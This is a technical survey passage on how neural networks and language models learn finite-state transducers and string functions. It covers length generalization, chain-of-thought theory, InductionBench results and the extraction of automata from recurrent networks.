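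Nelson and colleagues found attention necessary in their experiments, but more data and training time can partly replace it. Wang (2023), in *Learning Transductions and Alignments with RNN Seq2seq Models*, trained simple networks without attention to copy whole words. Tripling the data and training time raised their accuracy from about 6% to 85%. With attention, much smaller networks reached 99% on a twelfth as many examples. Haley and Wilson report that encoder-decoders can also learn infixation, which inserts material inside a word, from modest training sets.

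### Words longer than any in training

Wang also tested word lengths that the networks had not seen. The networks trained on 10,000 random words of 6 to 15 letters over a 26-letter alphabet. Wang then tested them on new words of these lengths, and on words of 1 to 5 and 16 to 30 letters. The table gives the percentage of outputs that were entirely correct for the best of three LSTMs:

| Task | With attention, seen lengths | With attention, unseen lengths | Without attention, seen lengths | Without attention, unseen lengths |
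|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the input unchanged | 100.0 | 36.4 | 77.6 | 10.0 |
| Reverse it | 99.9 | 25.8 | 92.9 | 12.4 |
| Write it twice | 99.6 | 20.3 | 55.2 | 6.2 |
| Write it once for each of its letters | 73.9 | 6.1 | 38.0 | 0.2 |

The top row is the most surprising. A transducer with one state and 26 arrows can repeat its input. About 3,300 training words cross each arrow, eight times the threshold from the random machines, but nearly two thirds of the outputs at unseen lengths contained a mistake.

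In their draft, Valvoda and colleagues suggested that low coverage explains why networks fail on longer inputs. Lake and Baroni's networks solved SCAN after training on a random sample of commands, but the best scored only 21% when trained on commands with short outputs and tested on those with longer ones. Splitting data by length does reduce coverage of the transitions that long words use, but Wang's result shows that networks can fail on longer words even when coverage is high.

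Generalization also depends on the range of training lengths. In preliminary work, Wang trained networks with attention on words of 11 to 30 and 41 to 60 letters. The networks correctly handled words of 31 to 40 letters, which were missing from training, but not words longer than 60. This is consistent with the length bounds for transformers described earlier, although those bounds concern a different architecture.

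It makes a large difference whether a network writes as it reads or only after reading the whole word. An encoder-decoder reads the whole word first, so it has to keep track of positions even to repeat a word. Wang reports that a recurrent network that writes one letter after each letter it reads learned to repeat its input and could handle words of 10,000 letters. That network had a few hundred weights, while the encoder-decoders had millions.

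It also helps explain why reversing a word was easier than repeating it for LSTMs without attention, although no one-way transducer can reverse words of every length. To reverse a word, the network starts with the letter it read most recently, whereas to repeat the word it has to start with the letter it read longest ago.

### Setting the coverage directly

Valvoda and colleagues measured coverage but did not set it independently of the machine. Machines with low coverage also tended to have more states, so the results don't show how much of the difficulty came from coverage itself. Some of the same researchers later developed a way to separate the two by controlling exactly how often a training set uses chosen transitions (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026, *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*).

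They study probabilistic automata, which generate words by choosing each transition with a fixed probability. To produce, say, 500 words that use the chosen transitions exactly 1,000 times in total, their method works in three steps:

1. For every state, compute the probability that a random walk from there will use the chosen transitions exactly 0, 1, 2 or more times before the word ends.
2. Use these probabilities to divide the 1,000 uses at random among the 500 words.
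3. Generate each word letter by letter, adjusting the probabilities at each step so that the word uses up its share exactly.

The result has the same distribution as drawing complete training sets at random and keeping only those with the right total. That simpler method would be impractical because random sets very rarely have totals far from the usual one.

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next letter on data from random automata with 50 states and 10 letters. They measured the error in the predicted probabilities relative to the automaton's, counting only the part that involved the chosen transitions. When they controlled how often a letter occurred, the error fell as the count rose. When they only observed the counts in ordinary samples, the error first rose, peaked at about 250 occurrences, and then fell. The initial rise occurred because the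 automata that naturally produced few occurrences were easier to learn for other reasons, not because more data made learning harder.

Difficulty also varied between states of a single automaton. In one automaton with 40 states, the hardest of the eight states examined differed between the two architectures. In a smaller automaton that included a version of parity, the transformer's error at one of the parity states stopped falling as the number of examples grew, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's.

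These results support the idea that coverage matters, but they are evidence against a single threshold for all transitions. They don't give an equivalent of the number 400 for transformers, because the models predicted letters of a language instead of turning one string into another.

### Pretraining on simulated transducers

The networks in these experiments started from random weights. In *SIP*, Lindemann, Koller and Titov (2023) instead first trained a transformer on other transducers. They generated 40,000 deterministic machines with 2 to 4 states and 5 to 25 symbols, and took five input-output pairs from each, with inputs of up to 35 symbols. They trained the transformer to predict the output from a description of the machine and an input.

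The description lists every transition as a vector that encodes its two states, the symbol it reads, what it writes, and whether the word may end there. The five pairs therefore don't need to cover the whole machine, which may have up to 100 transitions, too many for five pairs. This trains the transformer to run machines rather than infer them from examples.

A new task comes with no such description, so Lindemann and colleagues replace it with adjustable vectors, which start from the average of several earlier descriptions, and train on input-output pairs alone. Adjusting only these vectors did not work well for tasks unlike those in pretraining, so they also adjust all the transformer's weights, with a higher learning rate for the vectors.

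The pretrained model learned from fewer examples and generalized better beyond its training data on tasks that suit transducers. These tasks included imitating machines more complex than any in pretraining, and real tasks such as converting spelling to sound and shortening *Jane Doe* to *J. Doe*. When the model learned a new machine, its internal activity tracked that machine's states, although it had never been given a description of the machine.

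Pretraining plays a similar role to the known diagram in SOSFIA, but it doesn't fix the states in advance. It makes transducer-like behavior easier to learn, and the model can still depart from that behavior when the data require it. However, no theorem specifies a sample from which the model will recover the function exactly. The bias also depends on the kind of machine used in pretraining. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) uses the same approach with transformations of syntax trees, to prepare models for tasks that depend more on grammatical structure than on left-to-right order.

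## Learning from visible intermediate steps

Most of the learners so far received only inputs and finished outputs. A learner that also receives the intermediate steps of a computation can learn tasks that are not subsequential functions, such as multiplication, which no finite-state transducer can do for numbers of every length. Papazov and Flammarion show that learning such a computation from its visible steps is itself a problem of learning a transducer.

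### From Turing machines to transducers

A Turing machine has a finite-state controller and an unlimited tape of cells, each holding one symbol or a blank. At each step, the controller reads one cell, writes a symbol there, stays put or moves one cell left or right, and changes state. Turing machines can compute anything that an ordinary computer program can.

A simple one can apply the final-d rule. It moves right until it reaches the blank after the word, steps back, and changes the last letter to t if it is a d. It never has to hold back a d, because it can return and overwrite it. On the input d, it takes three steps:

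| Step | State | Reads | Writes | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Going right | d | d | Right |
| 2 | Going right | blank | blank | Left |
| 3 | At the last letter | d | t | Stays and halts |

The learner sees every column except the state. The symbols in the "Reads" column form the input string d, blank, d. The last two columns form the output string (d, right), (blank, left), (t, stay), where each letter is an action. The controller is a transducer that writes one action for each symbol it reads, and the trace is one of its input-output pairs. The trace shows that the controller has more than one state, because it reacts to d differently in steps 1 and 3.

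The same conversion works for every Turing machine. The resulting transducers are Mealy machines, like the ones Valvoda and colleagues sampled, so each action lines up with the symbol that caused it.

### What each kind of data allows

As we saw, no learner can identify all total computable functions from inputs and outputs alone. A learner that tries Turing machines one by one cannot always determine whether a candidate that is still running will give the right answer or never stop.

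Knowing the form of the time limit removes this difficulty, even if the learner doesn't know the limit's constants. This is why the polynomial-time functions are identifiable, and Papazov and Flammarion prove the same for every other class defined by a computable time limit. The learner starts with a small number C, runs the first C Turing machines on every example for as long as the limit with constant C allows, and returns the first machine that gets them all right. If none does, it increases C. Eventually every unsuitable machine that comes before a correct one gives a wrong answer or runs out of time.

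Rough time bounds on the examples can replace the known limit. Each example then comes with a number that, multiplied by some fixed constant, is at least the number of steps the machine took. The learner need not know the constant. For example, the learner could type inputs into a terminal and time the replies in seconds, without knowing how many steps the machine takes per second. With these bounds, a similar search identifies every function that a Turing machine can compute, including partial functions, which the learner has to get right only where they have an output. If the machine behind the terminal is not a Turing machine, the proof also assumes that a Turing machine can simulate it with a limited slowdown.

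A full trace contains the exact number of steps, so it cannot add any functions to this list. But it lets the learner search through transducers instead of Turing machines. A transducer writes one action per symbol, so the learner can always finish checking it against a trace. Trying every transducer in order is still too slow to be practical.

### Small machines that need long examples

Transducers of this kind have characteristic samples of polynomial size if the sample may contain any input string. Papazov and Flammarion prove that for Turing machines, no computable function of the machine's size bounds the size of the sample, even if the learner sees full traces and every machine runs in linear time.

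To prove this, take any program P and build two Turing machines, Yes and No. On a word of n letters, both run P for n steps. If P halts within that time, Yes outputs 1 and No outputs 0. Otherwise both stop, and their traces are identical. If P ever halts, the two machines compute different functions, so at least one of their characteristic samples must contain a word long enough for P to halt.

If an algorithm could compute a limit on the size of these samples, we could find out whether P ever halts by comparing Yes and No on every word up to that limit. This would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The words needed to tell Yes and No apart can be extremely long even for small programs. One Turing machine with five states and two symbols halts only after 47,176,870 steps, so if P is this machine, Yes and No behave identically on every shorter word.

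This does not contradict the result for transducers, because the learner can't choose what the controller reads. If it could, a string with no more symbols than the controller has states would reach the arrow on which Yes and No differ. But the controller reads from the tape, whose contents depend on its earlier actions. In the three-step example, the controller leaves a d behind, reads the blank and steps back, so it must read d again. No word produces the string d, blank, n. The learner has to be right only on strings that occur, so arrows that no word uses don't matter. The difficulty comes from arrows that the controller uses only after a very long computation.

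A single long word is enough to distinguish Yes from No, so Papazov and Flammarion suggest that the number of examples may be a fairer measure than their total length. It is an open question whether a polynomial number of traces is always enough for an efficient learner.

A cooperative teacher can make the traces more informative. For every total computable function, Papazov and Flammarion construct a Turing machine that labels its own steps. Each time the machine takes an arrow, it writes a symbol unique to that arrow, and at the next step it replaces that symbol with the intended one. They pair this machine with an algorithm that first merges the two states whose merger would combine the most states of the tree. The algorithm can't learn every transducer, but with the labels it needs at most one example for each arrow.

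### A transducer made of matrices

Gradient descent offers a faster alternative to trying every transducer, though without a guarantee. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, trained a differentiable finite-state transducer that works on an unlimited grid, like squared paper. It can move up and down as well as left and right. Its state is a list of numbers h, and each symbol x has three matrices:

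h_(t+1) = A(x_t) · h_t

write scores = B(x_t) · h_t

move scores = C(x_t) · h_t

The model writes the highest-scoring symbol and makes the highest-scoring move. As in Mohri's model, one entry of h per state is enough to reproduce a controller exactly, and training can run in parallel.

The training traces came from hand-written expert controllers that add and multiply by the methods taught in school. At each step, the model received the symbol that the expert read, and training moved the model's scores toward 1 for the expert's action and toward 0 for all others. The model never received the expert's states, but the researchers set the length of h to the number of those states, which ranged from 12 for binary addition to 108 for decimal multiplication.

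| Task | Training traces | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 20 | 3 digits | 3,850 digits |
| Decimal addition | 225 | 3 digits | 2,450 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 750 | 5 digits | 600 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 180 digits |

The best models made no mistakes in these tests, which stopped only because the graphics processor ran out of memory. The tests included random numbers and also numbers that repeat a single digit, which are especially hard. Adding two 3,850-digit binary numbers takes about 30 million steps, while the longest training trace for addition had 70 steps. A model that made one random mistake per million steps would have almost no chance of finishing such a sum correctly.

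In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, a later extension, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) reached 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication, in both binary and decimal, without lengthening the training numbers. They also trained a model on 75 traces of an interpreter, a controller that reads a Turing machine's description from the grid and runs the machine. The traces covered five programs on inputs of up to five symbols. The model then ran these programs and five new ones on 500-symbol inputs without a mistake.

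Ordinary recurrent networks and GRUs also reached the length limits on the binary tasks, so the matrices are not essential. Success depended on the training settings. Of the nine training schedules for each arithmetic task, five reached the limit on each kind of addition, three on binary multiplication and two on decimal multiplication.

No finite set of tests can show that a model is correct on inputs of every length. Papazov and colleagues therefore extracted discrete controllers from trained models and proved the controllers correct for all valid inputs. The proofs apply to the networks only under further assumptions, which the experiments support but do not prove.

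The training traces alone did not determine the right algorithm. Papazov and colleagues constructed a faulty controller for binary addition that halts if the first number has a fourth digit. It has 14 states and the correct controller has 11, but the two produce identical traces for all 196 pairs of numbers with up to three digits. Five of six training runs still reached 5,000 digits with a variant of the model large enough to represent the faulty controller. Training evidently favored rules that keep working on longer inputs, but the reason is unknown.

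Traces also seem to reduce the number of examples needed. The Neural GPU, a 2015 network that learned from inputs and outputs alone, used about 200,000 examples of binary addition with up to 20 digits. It could add random 2,000-digit numbers but failed on some highly regular ones. The 2026 model learned binary addition from 25 traces. The comparison is inexact because a trace contains much more information than a sum and its answer, and the two networks and their training methods were very different.

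### Chain-of-thought training

A language model can also write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved that training on such steps makes even very simple models powerful. His linear models choose each token (here a 0 or a 1) by checking whether a weighted sum of the earlier tokens reaches a threshold.

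The theorem covers inputs of a fixed length. For any function that a Turing machine can compute on these inputs in T steps, there is a set of training chains, each of length polynomial in T, from which a linear model can efficiently learn a close approximation. The proof breaks the computation into threshold rules and includes the result of each one in the chain, so the model only has to learn one simple rule at a time.

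Hidden-set parity, which gradient descent could not learn from 60-bit inputs and answers, shows how much this can help. Let c be the number of 1s at the hidden positions. The chain writes c in binary, starting with the largest digit:

1. The first token is 1 if c is at least 32.
2. The second is 1 if what remains of c, after subtracting 32 if the first token was 1, is at least 16.
3. The next four tokens do the same for 8, 4, 2 and 1.

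Suppose a model must decide whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and it first writes that number in binary, one digit per token. If the string contains 37 ones, the model writes 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, and the final 1 means the answer is "odd". Each token depends on whether a weighted sum of the input bits and earlier tokens reaches a threshold, and simple algorithms can learn such rules efficiently. The number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the length of the string.

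Malach also trained a network without attention to multiply four-digit numbers, using chains that spelled out the whole multiplication. The network got 96.9% of new products exactly right, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4, a leading language model at the time. All the factors had four digits, so the experiment did not test length generalization.

Malach's proof uses a separate predictor for each position in the chain, so the number of examples it requires grows with the chain's length. A language model applies the same weights at every position. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this case for classes of predictors with a given VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. The number of examples needed grows at most with the logarithm of the chain's length if the learner sees the chains, but can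 grow in proportion to the length if it sees only the final answers.

Joshi and colleagues give a bound for any finite set of possible predictors, such as the networks of a fixed size and precision. The bound does not depend on the length of the chain, whether or not the learner sees the steps. Seeing them can still make the right predictor much easier to find, as it does for hidden-set parity.

Like Turing-machine traces, chains of thought store intermediate results outside the model and turn one hard learning problem into many easier ones. But Malach's theorem on chains of thought guarantees only a close approximation for one input length. A learner with full traces eventually finds the exact function for all lengths, though there is no computable limit on how much data it needs.

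The analogy fails when the text leaves out part of the computation. A Turing machine's trace omits only the controller's state, but someone who writes 17 × 24 = 340 + 68 = 408 also omits the carries. A transformer performs many calculations between one token and the next, and none of them appear in its text. It can also draw on any earlier token, and the text does not record which ones it used. The reduction to transducers needs this record because the symbols the controller reads form the transducer's input.

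Malach's theorem likewise requires chains that contain the intermediate steps of the target computation. It does not cover models trained on general text and then prompted to think step by step. When a chain omits steps, the learner has to work them out from the examples. If we remove the first five tokens from the parity chain, only the inputs and answers remain, and gradient descent again cannot find the hidden set.

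## Giving language models a sufficient sample in the prompt

A large language model can also try to infer a function from input-output pairs in its prompt, the text it reads before answering, without any change to its weights. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests this on strictly local functions. Each prompt is meant to contain a characteristic sample, which is enough for algorithms such as ISLFLA to recover the function exactly, and the model has to state the function's rules.

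### Generating the functions

Every rule has the same form: after a certain string, a certain letter becomes another letter or disappears. Letters that no rule mentions stay as they are. A program draws the rules at random under three constraints:

- No rule may repeat or contradict part of another.
- At least one rule must use the whole window of k letters, so its condition has k − 1 letters and the letter that changes is the last one.
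- If the conditions refer to the output, they must be strings that can occur there.

The functions come from three classes. In input strictly local functions, conditions refer to the input, while in left output strictly local functions they refer to the output. Right output strictly local functions work like the left ones, except that the machine reads from right to left.

The final-d rule doesn't fit this format because a condition can't refer to the end of the word. The machines also never have to delay output, the behavior that caused OSTIA so much trouble.

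Hua and colleagues varied the window k (2 to 4), the alphabet size (2 to 4 letters) and the number of rules (1 to 3 in their tables, but 2 to 4 in their text). They generated ten functions for each combination.

### Seven pairs that determine a function

Take the rule "a becomes b after b" over the letters a and b, with k = 2 and the condition referring to the input. These are all the words of up to two letters:

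| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| empty | empty |
| a | a |
| b | b |
| aa | aa |
| ab | ab |
| ba | bb |
| bb | bb |

With k = 2, the function's machine has the states START, A and B. If the machine writes output as soon as it reads each letter, we can find what every arrow writes by subtraction. The output for b is b and the output for ba is bb, so the arrow from B for the letter a writes b. The other five arrows copy their letter. The machine therefore turns bbaab into bbbab, and we can compute its output for any other word in the same way.

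The seven pairs are enough even if we allow machines that delay their output. The outputs for a and ba are a and bb, and both must end with the final output of A. Since they have no common ending, this final output is empty. The final output of B could be empty or b. If it is b, the machine writes each b one step later but still computes the same function.

### Sufficient for which learner?

The same pairs are not enough without the class and k. OSTIA, which uses neither, gets this function wrong. No pair continues after bb, so OSTIA merges BB with START, and its machine maps bba to itself instead of bbb.

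The learner needs to know the function class as well as the window size k. Suppose the condition refers to the output instead, so that a becomes b after a b that the machine has just written. All seven pairs stay the same. The two functions first differ on baa, which the input version turns into bba and the output version into bbb, so a learner given only k and these pairs could not choose between them.

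Hua and colleagues include the class, k and the alphabet in the prompt, and their sample consists of all words of up to k letters. For input strictly local functions, this is enough to determine the answer. ISLFLA also requires some longer words when a state has a nonempty final output, but no state in these functions has one.

Their definition for output strictly local functions is flawed because it takes every pair whose output has at most k letters, and this set can be infinite when rules delete letters. In one of their examples, with k = 3, the machine deletes each b that comes after ba in the output. The inputs ba, bab, babb and so on all give ba, so no prompt could contain the whole set.

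Chandlee and colleagues proved that a finite sufficient sample exists for the class. In this example, the pair bab, ba already covers the longer words, because the output after bab is the same as after ba, so the machine must treat the next b the same way. But Hua and colleagues don't explain how they chose a finite part of the set, so some of these prompts may not have been sufficient. The results for input strictly local functions don't have this problem.

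### Scores in early 2025

Hua and colleagues compared each model's rules with the shortest correct set of rules. Recall is the share of those rules that the model found, and precision is the share of the model's rules that were correct. Compatibility is the share of functions for which the model's rules reproduce every pair in the prompt.

For input strictly local functions, compatibility is a good test of whether a model has learned the function. If the model's rules give the correct output for every word of up to k letters, and every condition in them has at most k − 1 letters, the rules are correct for words of every length. A model could pass without learning the function only by using longer conditions to memorize the input-output pairs.

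The table shows the results for input strictly local functions with four letters and three rules. The prompts contained twice as many pairs as the characteristic sample, and the models reasoned in text before answering.

| Model | Compatibility, k = 2 | Compatibility, k = 3 | Compatibility, k = 4 | Recall, k = 4 | Precision, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 5% |
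| Llama 3.1 405B | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 10% | 0% | 13% | 2% |
| o1-mini | 80% | 10% | 0% | 37% | 22% |
| o3-mini | 90% | 80% | 10% | 73% | 60% |

Each setting has ten functions, so 10% is a single function and small differences mean little. The drop from k = 2 to k = 4 is too large and too consistent to be chance. At k = 4, o3-mini still found most of the rules, but it got the complete set right for only one function. It did about as well on the output strictly local classes, where it got the complete set right for one function out of ten in the left version and three in the right.

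A larger k also makes the sample longer, so the drop could be an effect of prompt length. The tables allow a rough check. The characteristic sample has 20 words with four letters and k = 2, and 30 words with two letters and k = 4. With three rules, o3-mini reproduced the data for nine functions out of ten in the first case and two in the second, while o1-mini did so for eight and zero. Prompt length can't explain a difference this large. Increasing the alphabet from two letters to four at k = 4 makes the sample eleven times as long, yet it had no consistent effect on o3-mini's scores.

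One likely reason is that the data contain so little evidence for each rule. With four letters and k = 4, the characteristic sample has 340 words. A rule with a three-letter condition changes exactly one of them, the word made of the condition followed by the target letter. The longer words that Hua and colleagues added may contain a few more cases. This lack of evidence fits their error analysis, in which models most often missed a rule completely. When a model found the right condition, it usually got the change right too.

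Hua and colleagues also gave o1-mini and o3-mini harder functions, with five letters, four or five rules, and k = 4 or 5. The models reproduced all the pairs in only two of 240 attempts across the three classes.

The overall score on the public leaderboard depends heavily on how much weight each setting gets. The leaderboard has 1,080 questions with five to eight letters and three to five rules. A setting's weight is proportional to the number of possible windows, so a setting with eight letters and k = 4 counts 164 times as much as one with five letters and k = 2. For the same answers, o3-mini's compatibility is 5.7% with these weights and 33.9% with logarithmic weights.

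### When more pairs make things worse

Extra correct pairs do not harm ISLFLA, but the language models' compatibility fell steeply as Hua and colleagues added new pairs. It was close to zero when the data were four or five times the size of the characteristic sample. Compatibility fell much less when they repeated the original pairs to make the prompt equally long.

The models must have produced worse rules when given the longer list. Compatibility requires the rules to reproduce every pair, but for input strictly local functions, a longer list is a stricter test only for answers that memorized the data. Rules that stay within the window and fit the original sample are correct, so they also fit any further pairs.

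The new words may have been harder to use. The characteristic sample already contains every word of up to k letters, so any new word must be longer. A longer word can contain several places where a rule applies, and the model then has to work out which letters caused which change.

Hua and colleagues interpreted the decline as evidence that the models' inductive reasoning is fragile. They also added solved examples of other functions to the prompt. With two letters, k = 2 and three rules, three such examples raised Llama 3.3 70B's compatibility from 20% to 70%. At k = 4 with three rules, compatibility stayed at zero.

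### Why a sufficient sample doesn't guarantee success

Hua and colleagues expect a model to be able to infer the function from a characteristic sample, because a polynomial-time algorithm can. But a language model may follow a different procedure, and the same data can be enough for one method but not for another, as with hidden-set parity.

A simple procedure is enough for these functions. It applies the subtraction from the seven-pair example to every word in the characteristic sample. If the result differs from the word's last letter, a rule applies. Cases with the same ending and the same change can then be combined into one rule. This last step needs care, because in one type of error that Hua and colleagues describe, a model replaces the rule "c becomes b after ab" with separate rules for aab, bab and cab. These rules miss the word abc because nothing comes before its ab.

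The low scores therefore mean that the models of early 2025 did not reliably carry out this procedure or an equivalent one. A model might have had no good method, or it might have had one and made a mistake somewhere among hundreds of comparisons. Such mistakes alone seem unlikely to explain o3-mini's failures with two letters and k = 4, where the prompt had only about sixty pairs.

Hua and colleagues conclude that models fail in "the simplest complexity class". The functions are simple in that their machines need only a short window, but this doesn't measure how hard it is to find the rules by reading a long list of pairs.

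### Tests of later models

Nobody appears to have published InductionBench results for models released in 2026, so how well they perform on it is unknown. Ginn and colleagues compared OSTIA with neural methods on real word lists, but did not test language models with examples in the prompt. Several other tests involve related tasks, but none can replace running InductionBench on the newer models.

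The closest work is *PBEBench* (Naik, Prakam and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark based on how sound changes build up in a language's history. The model receives five pairs of strings and has to find a sequence of two to five replacements, such as "replace every c with wa", that turns each input into its output. The order matters because one replacement can create or destroy the conditions for another. o3-mini solved 19.6% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 72.4%. When given the correct replacements in the wrong order, GPT-5 restored a working order 99.7% of the time. The best models solved fewer than 5% of the hardest problems, which have long sequences of replacements and fifty pairs.

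Any such sequence of replacements computes a subsequential function, but five random pairs will usually fit many different functions. Naik and colleagues accept any answer that reproduces the pairs, so a model can pass with rules that would fail on new words. They also found that more pairs slightly lowered the scores of two models. This may be partly because additional pairs can expose wrong rules that would otherwise have passed.

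Newer models also did better at inferring altered arithmetic. In *MatheMagic* (2025), GPT-4o-mini got 47.3% of answers right after seeing 512 examples and 71.4% when given the rule in words with no examples. GPT-5 scored 87.7% from the examples and 83.7% from the rule.

Models that reason at length before answering did best on InductionBench and PBEBench. However, *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such models did worse than models without extended reasoning on four games with hidden rules.

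The RegBench test puts 10 to 20 strings from an unknown probabilistic automaton in the prompt. As *ZeroS* (2026) describes it, the model predicts the next symbol, and a prediction counts as correct if the automaton allows that symbol. This is easier than identifying the automaton, because a model can predict one allowed symbol without identifying the others.

### Models that write and run code

A language model that can run programs can use them to compare hundreds of pairs. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a program to fit input-output pairs, runs it, checks where it fails and revises it. The model has instructions to try simple changes first, with constants before conditions and conditions before loops, and not to write a lookup table, which would fit the visible pairs perfectly. A solution must also pass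 hidden test cases. With DeepSeek V3.2, the average success rate rose from 32% for direct answers to 59% with this system. The targets were general programs, including geometric calculations, and no theorem guarantees that the visible pairs determine them.

A program can also help choose the examples. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) uses a language model to assign probabilities to candidate programs, then requests the outputs for inputs chosen to distinguish between them. These requests resemble the translation queries described earlier. On the CodeARC benchmark, the method raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over an agent that used only the language model, and it needed up to 10.5 fewer examples.

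On InductionBench, a model with access to code could implement ISLFLA, or the subtraction procedure above, in a short program, so Hua and colleagues asked participants not to use the known algorithms. They added a second leaderboard for functions whose next output depends jointly on a window of the input and a window of the output. They know of no algorithm that reliably learns this class from finite data, so they know of no sample that is guaranteed to be sufficient. Its prompts contain an arbitrary number of pairs, and the main score measures whether the model's rules reproduce them.

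## Extracting transducers from trained networks

A researcher can also train a small network on the examples and then look for a finite-state machine in its internal states, which tests fairly directly what the network has learned. Two prefixes with the same tails can be treated identically from then on, so a recurrent network that has learned the final-d rule does not need to distinguish nd from ntd. Its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes after each letter, might then form two groups, one for prefixes that end in d and one for all others. These groups would be the two states of the canonical transducer.

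### When hidden states must form groups

For some networks this grouping is unavoidable. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that if a recurrent network robustly carries out a finite automaton's computation, its hidden states must fall into separate regions corresponding to the states of the smallest such automaton. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a text on recurrent networks, gives matching conditions for machines with output. From every point in a region, reading a given letter must lead into the region of the correct next state and produce the correct output. These conditions prevent small numerical errors from building up over a long word. For the final-d rule, reading a d anywhere in either region must lead into the "d waiting" region.

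The theorem applies only to networks that compute the right answer for words of every length, and many trained networks don't, as Wang's experiments with longer words showed. *Fool's Gold* (Kolen, 1993) showed how extraction can mislead in such cases. Its example is a chaotic network with three state units. A thousand starting points within 0.01 of a common center spread over the network's whole range of states in about fifty steps. However finely we divide that range, points from one cell eventually end up in different cells, so no deterministic finite-state machine describes the network, but a clustering program would still return one. Kolen added that this may not matter if the user only wants a machine and discards the network afterward.

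### Early extraction methods

In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues (1991) divided the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals and treated each resulting cell as a possible state. They fed in letters, recorded which cell led to which, and minimized the resulting automaton. Their target was a random automaton with ten states and two letters, and they trained on the first 1,000 strings in alphabetical order. Three of four networks learned the training data, and two of these yielded exactly the target when q was 2. Other values of q mostly gave machines with more than 100 states, so they chose the small machine that appeared most often.

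Every network made mistakes on the 65,535 strings of up to 15 letters, usually on less than 1% of them. The extracted automaton made none, so it was more accurate than the networks but not an exact description of them.

A grid becomes impractical for larger networks, since 50 units give 2^50 cells even when q is 2. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) instead uses Angluin's L* algorithm with the network as the teacher. The method runs the network on a word to find out whether the word belongs to the language. It checks a proposed automaton by comparing it with a second one, built from a coarse division of the hidden states. If the two automata disagree on a word, the network's output for that word shows which is wrong. The method then either gives L* the word as a counterexample or splits a region of hidden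 states that was too coarse.

Every counterexample is a real error in the proposed automaton. But if the two automata agree, the network may still differ from both. In 36 of 54 experiments with random automata, the method recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on.

The method also finds errors that ordinary tests miss. One network trained to recognize simple email addresses made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, Weiss and colleagues found that it accepted *25.net*, which has no @ sign.

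### From word pairs to a transducer

Ginn and colleagues use a network only as a route to an accurate transducer, the case that worried Kolen least. Their method has six steps:

1. Align each output with its input, so that every input letter has its own piece of output, which may be empty. A sampling algorithm favors letter pairs that are common in the whole data set. For *run* and *runs*, the n might get the piece *ns*.
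2. Train a simple recurrent network to predict each piece from the hidden state so far and the next letter. Training also penalizes weights that magnify small differences between hidden states, which discourages the chaotic behavior in Kolen's example.
3. Run the network on the training inputs and on additional artificial ones, and record all the hidden states.
4. Group the hidden states into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centers.
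5. Draw arrows between the clusters, and split any cluster whose arrows conflict.
6. Remove states that no input can reach, and minimize the machine.

The artificial inputs add arrows that the training words never use. For inflection, they combine known words with different grammatical tags. For the other tasks, they are strings of up to six symbols built from short sequences that occur in the data. Their outputs are the network's predictions, while the training words keep their correct outputs.

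We can illustrate step 5 with the earlier function that copies its input until the first a and then changes every later b to a. Suppose one cluster contains these four hidden states, perhaps because all four prefixes end in c (the numbers are invented):

| Read so far | Hidden state | Output if b comes next |
|---|---|---|
| c | (0.1, 0.8) | b |
| bc | (0.2, 0.9) | b |
| ac | (0.5, 0.8) | a |
| acc | (0.6, 0.9) | a |

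The cluster has two arrows for b with different outputs. If both occur often enough, the algorithm fits a boundary between the two kinds of points, for example where the first number is 0.35, and turns each side into a state. One state means "no a so far" and the other means "an a has occurred".

Splitting a cluster can cause new conflicts earlier in the machine. If another cluster contains the hidden states after b and ab, its arrow for c now has two destinations instead of one, so the algorithm checks that cluster again.

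If one of two conflicting arrows is rare, the algorithm deletes it. The finished transducer can therefore get some of its training pairs wrong, which never happens with OSTIA. But a single incorrect pair is less likely to damage the transducer.

### Results on real languages

Ginn and colleagues tested the transducers on new words and counted an output as correct only if it was right in full. These are the results for some of their data sets. The experts were linguistics students who wrote transducers for the inflection data by hand, and DD-OSTIA is the version with a different order of merges:

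| Data set | Expert | OSTIA | DD-OSTIA | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, Chewa | 100% | 61.8% | 53.3% | 99.3% |
| Inflection, Cebuano | 86.5% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 86.5% |
| Inflection, Ingrian | 92.9% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 43.8% |
| Inflection, Swahili | 100% | 56.9% | 54.1% | 52.6% |
| Spelling to sound, Georgian | – | 1.3% | 5.6% | 59.6% |
| Spelling to sound, French | – | 4.7% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
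| Spelling to sound, Korean | – | 2.9% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Old spellings, Slovenian | – | 64.4% | 62.8% | 80.1% |
| Old spellings, German | – | 25.1% | 22.3% | 21.4% |
| Old spellings, Portuguese | – | 55.9% | 54.6% | 50.3% |
| Old spellings, Icelandic | – | 58.1% | 56.3% | 50.7% |

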